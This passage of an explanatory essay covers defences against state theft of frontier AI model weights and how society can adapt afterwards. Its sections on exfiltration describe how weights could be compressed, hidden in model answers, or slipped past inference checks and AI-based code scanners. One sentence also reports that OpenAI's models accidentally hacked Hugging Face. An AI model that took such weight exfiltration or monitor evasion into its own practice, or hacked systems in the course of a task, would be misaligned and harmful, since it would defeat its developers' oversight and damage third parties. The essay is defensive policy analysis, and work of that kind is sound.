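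The industry disagrees about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet them. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March has other weaknesses. Laiba Rehman, a blogger who stresses that she has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the Commerce Department could choose just one method. If it chose periodic inspections, a smuggler who knew the schedule could move chips before the inspectors arrived. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. Congress is considering adding the bill to its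 annual defence legislation, with the final text due in December.

Even a good version would do little about a state that had already stolen a model. It covers chips that companies export or move within a foreign country after the rules take effect. It wouldn't cover Huawei's chips, and it would come too late for most of the smuggled chips already in China. A state could also disconnect a newer chip from the internet. The missing replies would show that something was wrong and might expose the smuggler, but the chip would keep working unless its maker had designed it to stop.

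Requirements to report chip use have the same problem. A government could require cloud companies to report unusually large jobs, or ask chipmakers to build chips that log their own activity. A state that ran the stolen model in its own data centre could ignore the reporting rule and switch off or falsify the logs. Outsiders can estimate how much computing power a country has, as Epoch AI does for Horinger from satellite pictures of cooling towers, but the pictures don't show which model is running.

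Location checks and usage reports could do more about onward leaks. Criminals who received the weights would need a dozen or more powerful chips to run the model, and many would rent them. A cloud company that checked its customers' identities might turn some of these criminals away, or give investigators a name afterwards. The company would have trouble spotting them by usage alone, because a small group running a stolen model on 16 chips looks much like a start-up running a legal one.

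## What does better security buy after the first theft?

Like an export control, better security does nothing about a model the thief already has. It can still protect every model the developer trains afterwards, and it can keep other thieves from stealing the same model.

The next model may matter more than the stolen one. For example, a state that stole GPT-5.6 Sol but couldn't get back in would have missed the jump in hacking ability that came with GPT-6 Astra, unless its own researchers could match it.

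Security that failed against a leading state may still stop weaker thieves, who would add to the danger even if the first thief is careful. Suppose each holder of the weights has an independent 10% chance a year of letting them leak. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 10% with one holder and 34% with four.

### The know-how behind the weights

The developer's know-how is still worth protecting after a theft because it would help the thief with later models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A state that keeps obtaining the newest methods can keep up with the developer if it has the chips, data and engineers to use them. China has more of these than Russia or North Korea.

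Even if the thief took some know-how along with the weights, the developer's staff keep producing more. Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain it. The experts they consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit human weaknesses such as careless talk. Some of the most valuable methods are simple enough that someone could learn them by overhearing a phone call.

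Brundage expects protecting most of this know-how to cost too much. The RAND researchers are more hopeful about the cheaper steps, such as classifying documents, dividing up networks and watching for insider threats. Their top two security levels require much more, including shielded offices and limits on researchers' travel and communication. After an early theft, the cheaper steps still look worthwhile because they slow the thief's progress towards the next model. The strictest steps could slow the developer's research more than the thief's.

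### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic already limits how fast data can leave its systems. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers build such a limit into the hardware around the weights, so that it holds even if nobody notices the attack. The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the legitimate output that has to leave.

The benefits of better security may be smaller than they look. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that an attacker willing to retrain the model afterwards could compress the weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, potentially cutting the time needed to smuggle them out from months to days.

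A developer therefore has to base the bandwidth limit on the compressed size of the weights. At one megabit per second, copying a trillion weights takes three months at one byte per weight, but only about two weeks at roughly one bit per weight. To get back to three months, the developer would have to cut the limit to about 150 kilobits per second. That is enough for about 90 agents each sending plain text at 50 tokens a second, or a few hundred if the developer compresses the text.

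A company that wants thousands of agents doing AI research would have to keep most of their output inside. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results before they leave, or sending short experiment plans to weaker models outside, which carry them out.

Brown and colleagues also recommend separating the servers that run the language model from those that assemble images and speech, which have to send out far more data. Under their rough assumptions for a model with 1.8 trillion weights, stealing a compressed copy by hiding it in text answers would take about six months, or four days if each user also received one image a day.

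Delay helps only if someone uses it to catch the thief. The same paper assumes a 0.1% chance of detection per day, which gives the developer only about a 17% chance of noticing the thief within those six months.

### Checking what the server sends

An attacker who controls a model's server could hide pieces of the weights in its answers by changing some of the words. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a check for this. It relies on the fact that a model picks its words with a random number generator that starts from a known number, the seed. With the same model, prompt and seed, an honest server should produce almost the same text every time. The check has three steps:

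1. The system that passes answers to users logs each prompt, answer and seed, along with the version of the model.
2. An isolated server picks answers at random and runs them through a trusted copy of the model. It can read a whole answer in one pass, which is several times faster than writing it again.
3. The server calculates how likely an honest run would have been to produce each token. Security staff investigate if too many tokens look wrong.

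Runs without tampering still differ a little, because rounding depends on the order in which chips do the arithmetic. In the researchers' experiments, this left about 2% of tokens undetermined. An attacker can hide data in those tokens without standing out, but risks getting caught by changing more of the text.

The team tested the check on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 chat prompts. On the largest, it left an attacker with less than 0.5% of the normal capacity for hidden data, with a false-positive rate below 1%. For a one-terabyte model and about a terabyte of outgoing traffic a day, a theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after twelve weeks, so a thief who needed 200 days would end up with an outdated model.

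However, Rinberg and colleagues assume the weights can't be compressed. Shrinking them from one byte to about one bit each would cut the 200 days to about a month. The developer would still have time to respond, but the stolen model would be fairly recent. The 0.5% is an upper bound, though, and a real attacker would probably manage less. That bound could rise if the attacker found prompts that leave more tokens undetermined, which the researchers didn't rule out.

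The method also assumes that the log and the checking server haven't been compromised, that the attacker has no other channel out, and that nobody physically removes a disk. A leading state would look for ways to break all of these assumptions. A developer could run the same check on the answers its staff and agents receive from an unreleased model, but it wouldn't cover researchers who work on the weights directly. The check also finds faults in the software that runs the model, so it is useful even if nobody tries to steal anything.

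### Marks that show where a copy came from

Brown and colleagues compared three ways of changing model weights to protect them. They first trained a small model to have weights that were harder to compress. This raised the compressed size by only 3–10%, so a theft that would have taken 30 days might take 31 to 33.

Another defence rearranges the weights at regular intervals without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Researchers found that an attacker could convert the pieces to a standard form and get a single layer working again after tens of training steps. Rebuilding the entire model seemed much harder, so the defence might slow a thief down, but a developer shouldn't rely on it.

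The researchers thought a forensic watermark was the most promising option. The developer makes tiny changes to randomly chosen weights to encode a 128-bit message giving the time and the data centre or server. Computing the mark for one layer took 0.1 seconds on a single chip. The researchers could still read the message without errors after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens.

A state would probably train its copy on far more than 1.2 million tokens, and the researchers didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. A thief who compressed the model with a different method would also change the weights much more. A distilled copy presumably wouldn't carry the mark, since distillation produces a new set of weights.

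Like other ways of tracing models, the mark is useful only if the stolen copy leaks or an intelligence service obtains it. The developer could then learn which site the thief had broken into and close that route before training another model there. Defenders could also learn from what date to assume the thief had the model. Because the mark is so cheap, it is probably worth adding to every copy of the weights, including those saved during training.

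### Finding out about a theft

Developers probably won't notice every theft. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, argued that most state attacks go undetected. His evidence is that most targets in leaked NSA records never appeared in public reports of break-ins. Some victims may have known and kept quiet, so the comparison probably overstates how many attacks go unnoticed.

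Better detection also makes the absence of an alarm more informative. Suppose a developer puts the chance of an early theft at 20%. If its systems would catch only one theft in five, the absence of an alarm lowers that chance to about 17%. If they would catch four in five, it falls to about 5%. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, patching became a better investment than monitoring once the chance of a theft passed 16%. A developer with weak detection should therefore put patching first, while one with good detection could reasonably stay with monitoring.

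If a developer learns of a theft, it can warn defenders, investigate how the intruder got in and keep its next model off the affected systems. Other developers can search for signs of the same intruder, who has probably tried them too. The government can stop basing its plans on the rival being several months behind.

If a developer later became suspicious, even without being certain, it could use the inference check's logs to review old answers, as long as it had kept the logs where the attacker couldn't alter them.

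### Chips that don't give up the weights

Today, an attacker who takes over the host computer that controls an AI chip may be able to read the weights as they pass through. Under the SL5 standard, the weights would reach the chip encrypted, and the chip would decrypt them internally. The chip would block the host from reading its memory and encrypt any data before sending it out. It would also run only approved code and prove its identity with a secret key. If somebody tampered with the chip, it might erase its data.

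Today's chips do only part of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area of a separate processor, and commercial chips aren't designed to resist physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to get data out. Developers could prevent this by having the chip check the order of operations, or by allowing only larger blocks of code that they have already tested for leaks.

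*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes going further with "secure weight modules", hardware that would protect weights where the secure areas of ordinary processors aren't good enough. The modules might also let governments use powerful models in very sensitive settings.

New chip security features take years to design, and chipmakers must include them before production starts. Secure chips are therefore a poor response to a theft that has just happened, but a better investment for a developer that expects thieves to keep trying for a decade. A state that stole the weights could also use similar chips to guard its copy, which would reduce the danger that the weights leak further.

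### What SL5 would require

The SL5 standard comes from a task force that includes security engineers from AI companies. Its first draft, from March 2026, concentrates on measures that developers have to start years ahead. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029, developers will be able to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to.

| Requirement | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| The network has no connection to the outside world | The developer can't serve customers from it |
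| The weights stay in "enclaves", each inside a single building | Large transfers go by encrypted disk, which may rule out training across several sites |
| Only tested and signed code runs in an enclave | Researchers can't try out code interactively on the weights |
| Staff work in shielded rooms without wireless devices | Construction takes years |
| Two people with the highest clearance are always present, and escort everyone else | The company has to vet and monitor more staff |
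| Incoming data waits in isolation for screening | New data arrives later, and screening still misses sophisticated attacks |

Offices in other cities could connect to the network over encrypted links if they followed the same rules, so engineers wouldn't all have to move to a data centre in the desert. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by a leading state.

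An SL5 network can't have outside connections, so a developer that wanted to sell access to a model would have to put a copy on less protected servers. SL5 therefore mainly protects models before release, or models that the developer never releases. Protection before release is what's needed to prevent early theft, and the standard's main use case is a company close to automating its AI research.

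The six-month switch-on time is less reassuring, because if a theft prompted the switch to SL5, the state would have that long to steal newer models. Anthropic could train two more generations in that time if it kept up the pace at which it replaced Fable 5. A developer that waits for proof of a theft before switching to SL5 will probably lose more than one model.

Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he said he had no well-calibrated estimate. He also cited RAND's view that the necessary research might take up to five years.

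### How much should developers spend?

In a 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, placed most frontier developers between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, said the effort was probably about three years late but could still succeed. She argued that American developers would need security against sabotage even if China caught up. Once AI does much of the research, a well-timed attack could set a developer back so far that it never regains the lead.

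Her argument still applies after an early theft, and may become stronger. A state that has the model can study it for weaknesses and plan better sabotage. It also has more to gain from sabotage, because slowing the developer down keeps the stolen copy competitive for longer.

In 2024 Ladish said he expected that states had already stolen model weights, but that the models of the time weren't dangerous enough for this to be a catastrophe. He still wanted money spent on protecting later models. He doubted that companies would pay for Security Level 5 (SL5) on their own, since those that did would fall behind those that didn't, and he favoured a partnership with government. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* similarly proposes a national programme.

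Brundage starts by agreeing with much of what "security doomers" believe. He uses the term for people who think that developers can't keep AI systems from the best state hackers, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He thinks a measure that halved a company's speed would be untenable when its rivals are only months behind, and that requiring security clearances for everyone would exclude the many foreign researchers American companies depend on.

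But he thinks developers can protect the weights of their most important models without locking up everything else. Few people need to touch the weights directly, even among researchers, and other industries protect things they also have to use. For example, organisations that vouch for the identity of websites keep secret keys that would be worth billions to a thief, yet people rely on those keys whenever they shop online. He wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing better tools, and developers to adjust protection to how sensitive each model is.

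An early theft does little to weaken this position, because Brundage never promised to protect every model. It does affect which models need the strongest protection. A developer that waits until release to decide that a model is sensitive will have left it exposed during the months when a state would most like to steal it. Finished models behind a narrow interface are also easier to protect than models still being trained and studied, which researchers need to access in more ways. Thiergart noted in 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Moving them into the data centre would be a much cheaper first step than reaching SL5.

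Secure weights also make winning a race to powerful AI more valuable and losing it worse, which may encourage racing. An early theft could strengthen this effect because it puts the thief close behind the developer. If the developer then secures its next model, the thief can't count on stealing it and has to build its own.

But a developer that expects its next model to be stolen too can't count on a lead that gives it time for safety work, and better security would help it keep one. The racing argument is therefore a reason to combine security with agreements to slow down. It would justify leaving weights unprotected only if repeated theft made both sides calmer, which seems unlikely when one side is losing its most valuable technology.

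Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem, in which one developer's efforts are worth much less if others don't match them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes the same point about some safety measures. It also lets the company accept security below its own recommended level if, for example, that security matches what other developers apply to similar models. If the leading companies are all near SL3, each could cite the others' weak security to justify its own.

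Once a state has stolen one company's model, it gains little from stealing an equally capable one from another, so the second company's security prevents less harm from that state. That security still keeps out other thieves, and it still matters against the same state if the second model is better at something the state wants, such as breaking encryption. A theft elsewhere reduces the value of security least for the company with the best model, because the state can't get an equally capable model from any other developer.

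## Which defences work whoever holds the weights?

Protecting likely targets can limit the harm a thief does with a stolen model, which better security around the weights can't do after the theft. A hospital that has fixed the flaws in its software is harder to break into, whether the attackers use a stolen model, a leaked copy or an open-weight model.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures that help society adapt to AI from attempts to control what AI can do or who gets it. Some adaptation measures make harmful uses less likely, some stop those uses from doing harm, and others limit the damage afterwards. For an attack on a hospital's computers, these could be criminal penalties, software fixes and backups, respectively. Penalties hardly deter a foreign intelligence service, but fixes and backups still help against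 it, though a state is more likely than a criminal gang to find a way around them.

### Fixing software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, an early-access programme for defenders, and gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

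Fixing the flaws has been much slower than finding them. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. The table shows how far work on the most serious flaws had progressed by 22 May.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| People checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
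| They agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers fixed it | 75 |

Some of the 530 reports went out unchecked because maintainers had asked for them directly. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, was suspicious of these numbers and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count of fixes. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old, the usual time a maintainer gets before a flaw becomes public. Some fixes appear without an announcement, so Anthropic probably missed a few. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked the company to slow down. These reasons are plausible,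 and since the numbers are more than six months old, the share fixed has probably risen a lot.

Anthropic also reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. That average presumably leaves out flaws that were still unfixed, so the true figure is likely longer. Companies can move faster with their own code. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, its code-scanning product, customers used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws.

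### Losing the head start

In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Defenders could use that time to fix flaws before most attackers could find them. If a state steals the weights early, defenders lose this head start against that state. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January and gives it to defenders on 1 March, and rivals catch up on 1 September. Without a theft, defenders are six months ahead of everyone who has to wait for a rival's model. If a state copies the weights on 1 January, it is two months ahead of the defenders.

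The state also has less to do than defenders do. It needs only a few flaws that work against its targets, and it can use each one as soon as it finds it. Defenders have to check each flaw, report it, write and test a fix, and then get every user to install it, because users remain exposed until they do.

Defenders get one advantage from using the same model as the thief. If Mythos finds a flaw for Mozilla, a stolen copy would probably find it too, so fixing the flaw denies the thief a way to attack. The overlap won't be complete, because a model can find different flaws each time it searches the same code. Even partial overlap is a good reason to give defenders the newest model early, even if an older one finds plenty of flaws.

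Glasswing also produced a list of flaws worth stealing. On 22 May the list included 827 confirmed serious flaws that Anthropic hadn't yet reported, and thousands more that nobody had checked. A state that got into the company's network might take the list along with the weights and save itself much of the search. Developers should guard such lists as carefully as the model, and keep them short by reporting flaws quickly.

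A software fix can help attackers because the changed code shows where the flaw was. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A stolen frontier model could probably do this faster. Publishing more fixes therefore protects people who update quickly but leaves everyone else more exposed until they update.

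### Replacing encryption

Two computers can agree on a secret key over an open connection, then use it to encrypt what they send. An eavesdropper who records the whole exchange can't work out the key without solving a mathematical problem that would take far too long, such as factoring a huge number. A large quantum computer could solve the problems that most of today's systems rely on, so NIST, the US standards agency, has approved "post-quantum" methods that rely on different problems.

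AI has added a second reason to switch. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

Three days earlier, on 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies had said in a joint statement that these discoveries were no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told owners of classified and military networks the same day to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption at once. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also urged organisations to switch as soon as possible, in *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*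 (Anthropic, 2026).

According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, nobody has said publicly which methods are affected, or whether the discoveries break them or only weaken them a little. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, mentions one rumour from Schneier, who heard from a source he trusts that P-256, a very widely used method, was broken. Cryptographers may call a method "broken" even when it is impractical to attack.

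These discoveries are close to the case of early theft, since they came from models the public couldn't use. A state that had copied one of those models would now know there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards so that the models they run won't help develop such attacks. Both companies are keeping the exact dates of the discoveries secret, which may be wise but prevents outsiders from judging how long a thief could have been working on the same problem.

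### Why recorded data stays exposed

New encryption protects only what people send after they switch. Adversaries can keep previously collected data for years, and later changes to the sender's software don't affect it.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb is to add the years a secret has to last to the years the switch will take. If the total is more than the time until an attacker can break the old encryption, some secrets will come out too soon. The table applies this rule to secrets that have to last ten years. Its dates are invented, and it assumes that the attacker has recorded everything.

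| Attacker can break the old encryption from | Switch finished | Messages exposed too soon |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 2030 | Those sent from 2022 to 2030 |
| 2032 | 2027 | Those sent from 2022 to 2027 |
| 2028 | 2030 | Those sent from 2018 to 2030 |
| 2028 | 2027 | Those sent from 2018 to 2027 |

A theft that brought the break forward from 2032 to 2028 would expose four more years of old messages, and even the fastest switch could not protect them. Defenders can still act on the contents, for example by changing passwords that appeared in old messages or moving an informant named in them. A faster switch reduces the number of new messages the attacker can add to its collection.

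Digital signatures are easier to fix. Devices use them to check, for instance, that an update comes from the software's maker. An attacker who can forge signatures can do harm only while devices still accept the old method, so completing the switch to a new one solves the problem.

Finishing the switch to quantum-resistant cryptography will take years. An executive order from June 2026 gives the US government's most important systems until 2030 to change how they agree on keys and until 2031 to change their digital signatures. The remaining systems have until 2035. The NSA once estimated that new cryptography could take 20 years or more to reach every national security system, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years but now aim to finish their own switch in the first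 half of 2027.

Some equipment has built-in encryption that can't be changed, so its owners would have to replace the equipment. For systems that can't switch yet, the NSA suggests larger versions of established methods as a stopgap. Soghoian warns that a rushed switch costs much more than a planned one and can take important systems down. Organisations will have to weigh the expense and possible outages against the risk of waiting, without knowing which methods are weak.

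The new methods may have weaknesses too. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers judged that it would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). A thief with the same model could keep looking for a better attack. The NSA therefore wants "cryptographic agility", meaning systems whose owners can quickly replace one method with another. If the new standards are secure, though, they will protect against every attacker, however many copies of a model it runs.

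### Screening DNA and catching outbreaks

Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA, and most laboratories order theirs from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A leaked model can give an amateur instructions but not the DNA, so this screening still makes it harder to build a virus.

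Screening has gaps. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agree to screen orders, and they put their share of the world's commercial capacity at about 80%. Some of the rest may come from companies that don't screen. Companies that do screen can still miss dangerous orders. In 2023 Rey Edison, Kevin Esvelt and a colleague at MIT used simple tricks to disguise fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, ordered them from 38 suppliers and received fragments from 36. The FBI had approved the test, and the order came from a real biosecurity organisation, so the suppliers may have been less suspicious than they would be of a stranger.

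AI can help people get past screening by redesigning a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but the toxin might still work. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft published a test of this in *Science* in 2025. Some of the screening software missed many of the redesigned sequences. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers ran the test only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been dangerous. Screening companies will have to keep updating their software.

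Screening does little to restrain a state with its own laboratories, which can make DNA itself or start from a natural sample. It mainly defends against criminals and small groups who get the weights later. Leaving virology out of a model's training data mainly defends against the same groups, but screening works whichever model they use, including one trained on unfiltered data.

Detecting outbreaks is useful whoever caused them. Many cities test sewage for known viruses. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can also reveal unknown ones, though it costs more. If infections double every three days, spotting an outbreak when one person in 1,000 has been infected, rather than one in 100, gains about ten days.

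Ten days helps only if people can act in that time. In 2020, the first Western approval of a COVID-19 vaccine came nearly eleven months after the virus's genome was published. Stockpiled masks and cleaner indoor air can help from the first day because they don't have to be designed for a particular virus. They would also reduce the damage from natural pandemics, so they are a good investment even if nobody steals a model.

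These measures could discourage a state indirectly, because a contagious weapon is less attractive if the target country is likely to contain it and the attacker's own country may not. The measures do much less against a weapon like anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person, because most of the harm comes from the first release.

### How long do defenders have?

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, that attempts to restrict a dangerous AI ability to a few companies will eventually fail because the ability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. A few companies have it first, and later almost anyone can. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments and companies to use it to prepare. On this view, withholding a model helps only if defenders use the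 extra time to strengthen their defences.

The buffer's length depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI, the UK's AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, have measured this with their own tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by counting back to the day when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index from Artificial Analysis.

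| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (measured in October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro (on 3 December 2026) | 93 days |

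Measurements of the lag differ partly because they come from different tests. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short hacking tasks and seven months behind on attacks against whole networks, which are closer to what a real attacker does. The lag also grows every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

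Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a developer keeps a model private for two months and open-weight models catch up three months after its release, the full buffer is five months. Defenders who have to wait for the release can't use the first two months. A programme like Glasswing lets some of them use that time.

An early theft ends the buffer against the state that stole the weights, and a leak could end it against everyone else without warning, so preparing becomes more urgent.

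A buffer of three to seven months is long enough to patch a software flaw that takes two weeks to fix, though some users won't install the patch in time. It is too short to develop a vaccine, even at the speed achieved in 2020, and far too short to replace a government's encryption. Work on those slower defences has to begin before anyone has trained the dangerous model, based on a forecast. Better security and staged release can lengthen the buffer a little, so they complement adaptation even on Toner's view.

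### The August 2026 letter

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter on defence against AI-enabled hacking. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), they asked organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority for their leaders and fix existing weaknesses in their software. They also asked governments to coordinate warnings with industry, and leading AI companies to give defenders of critical infrastructure access to AI, money and training. They described the present as a "defenders' window", in which AI could help fix weaknesses that had built up over years.

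The signatories expected AI attacks to become more frequent and more complicated in the following months as companies built more capable models. Some of those companies had signed the letter, so they were asking hospitals and banks to prepare for a danger they were increasing. After several breaches that summer, including one in which OpenAI's models accidentally hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, some technology and government leaders wanted curbs on AI instead. Curbs on developers might slow the next model, but they wouldn't affect a model that a state had already stolen. The letter's advice would help against attacks using the stolen model if organisations could follow it in time.

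Many organisations can't patch their systems quickly. In April the Cloud Security Alliance and two other security organisations predicted that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI, as CyberScoop's *Here's how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with* reports. Unlike attackers, large organisations need approvals and legal checks before they change a system. Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, pointed to forgotten equipment, such as routers whose manufacturers went out of business long ago. With no manufacturer to write a fix, owners have to replace these routers or disconnect them from the internet.

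Arguments about open-weight models raise the same problem. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the OpenAI breach. A critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Both can be right about different defenders, since an AI company with its own engineers can respond within hours, while a hospital may have to wait for a scanner's maker to approve an update.

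Organisations that are slow to install security fixes may be best protected by measures that don't depend on any one fix arriving in time. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, logs that help staff notice an intruder, and logins that require more than a password. Tested backups also help by limiting the damage an attacker can do by destroying files, though they won't stop a spy from copying them.

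### Turning the model on the defences

A state can also use a stolen model to study the defences. It can analyse each published fix to find the flaw it corrects, test disguised DNA sequences against screening software, or search for weaknesses in new encryption. Defenders have to respond each time, and they may not know when an attack has succeeded.

The risk is greatest where the defence runs on the stolen model. If a company scans its code with a product built on the same weights, the thief can practise on its own copy until it finds a way to write malicious code that the model fails to flag, then try to get that code into software the company uses. A second scanner built on another developer's model would make this harder, since code that gets past one model may not get past the other. Ordinary checks that use no AI, such as requiring a trusted person to approve every change, would also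 make it harder.

Some attacks have no good defence yet. Nobody can take back recorded messages, and a new virus could spread widely before a vaccine exists. For these attacks, limiting how many people have the weights still prevents harm that adaptation can't.
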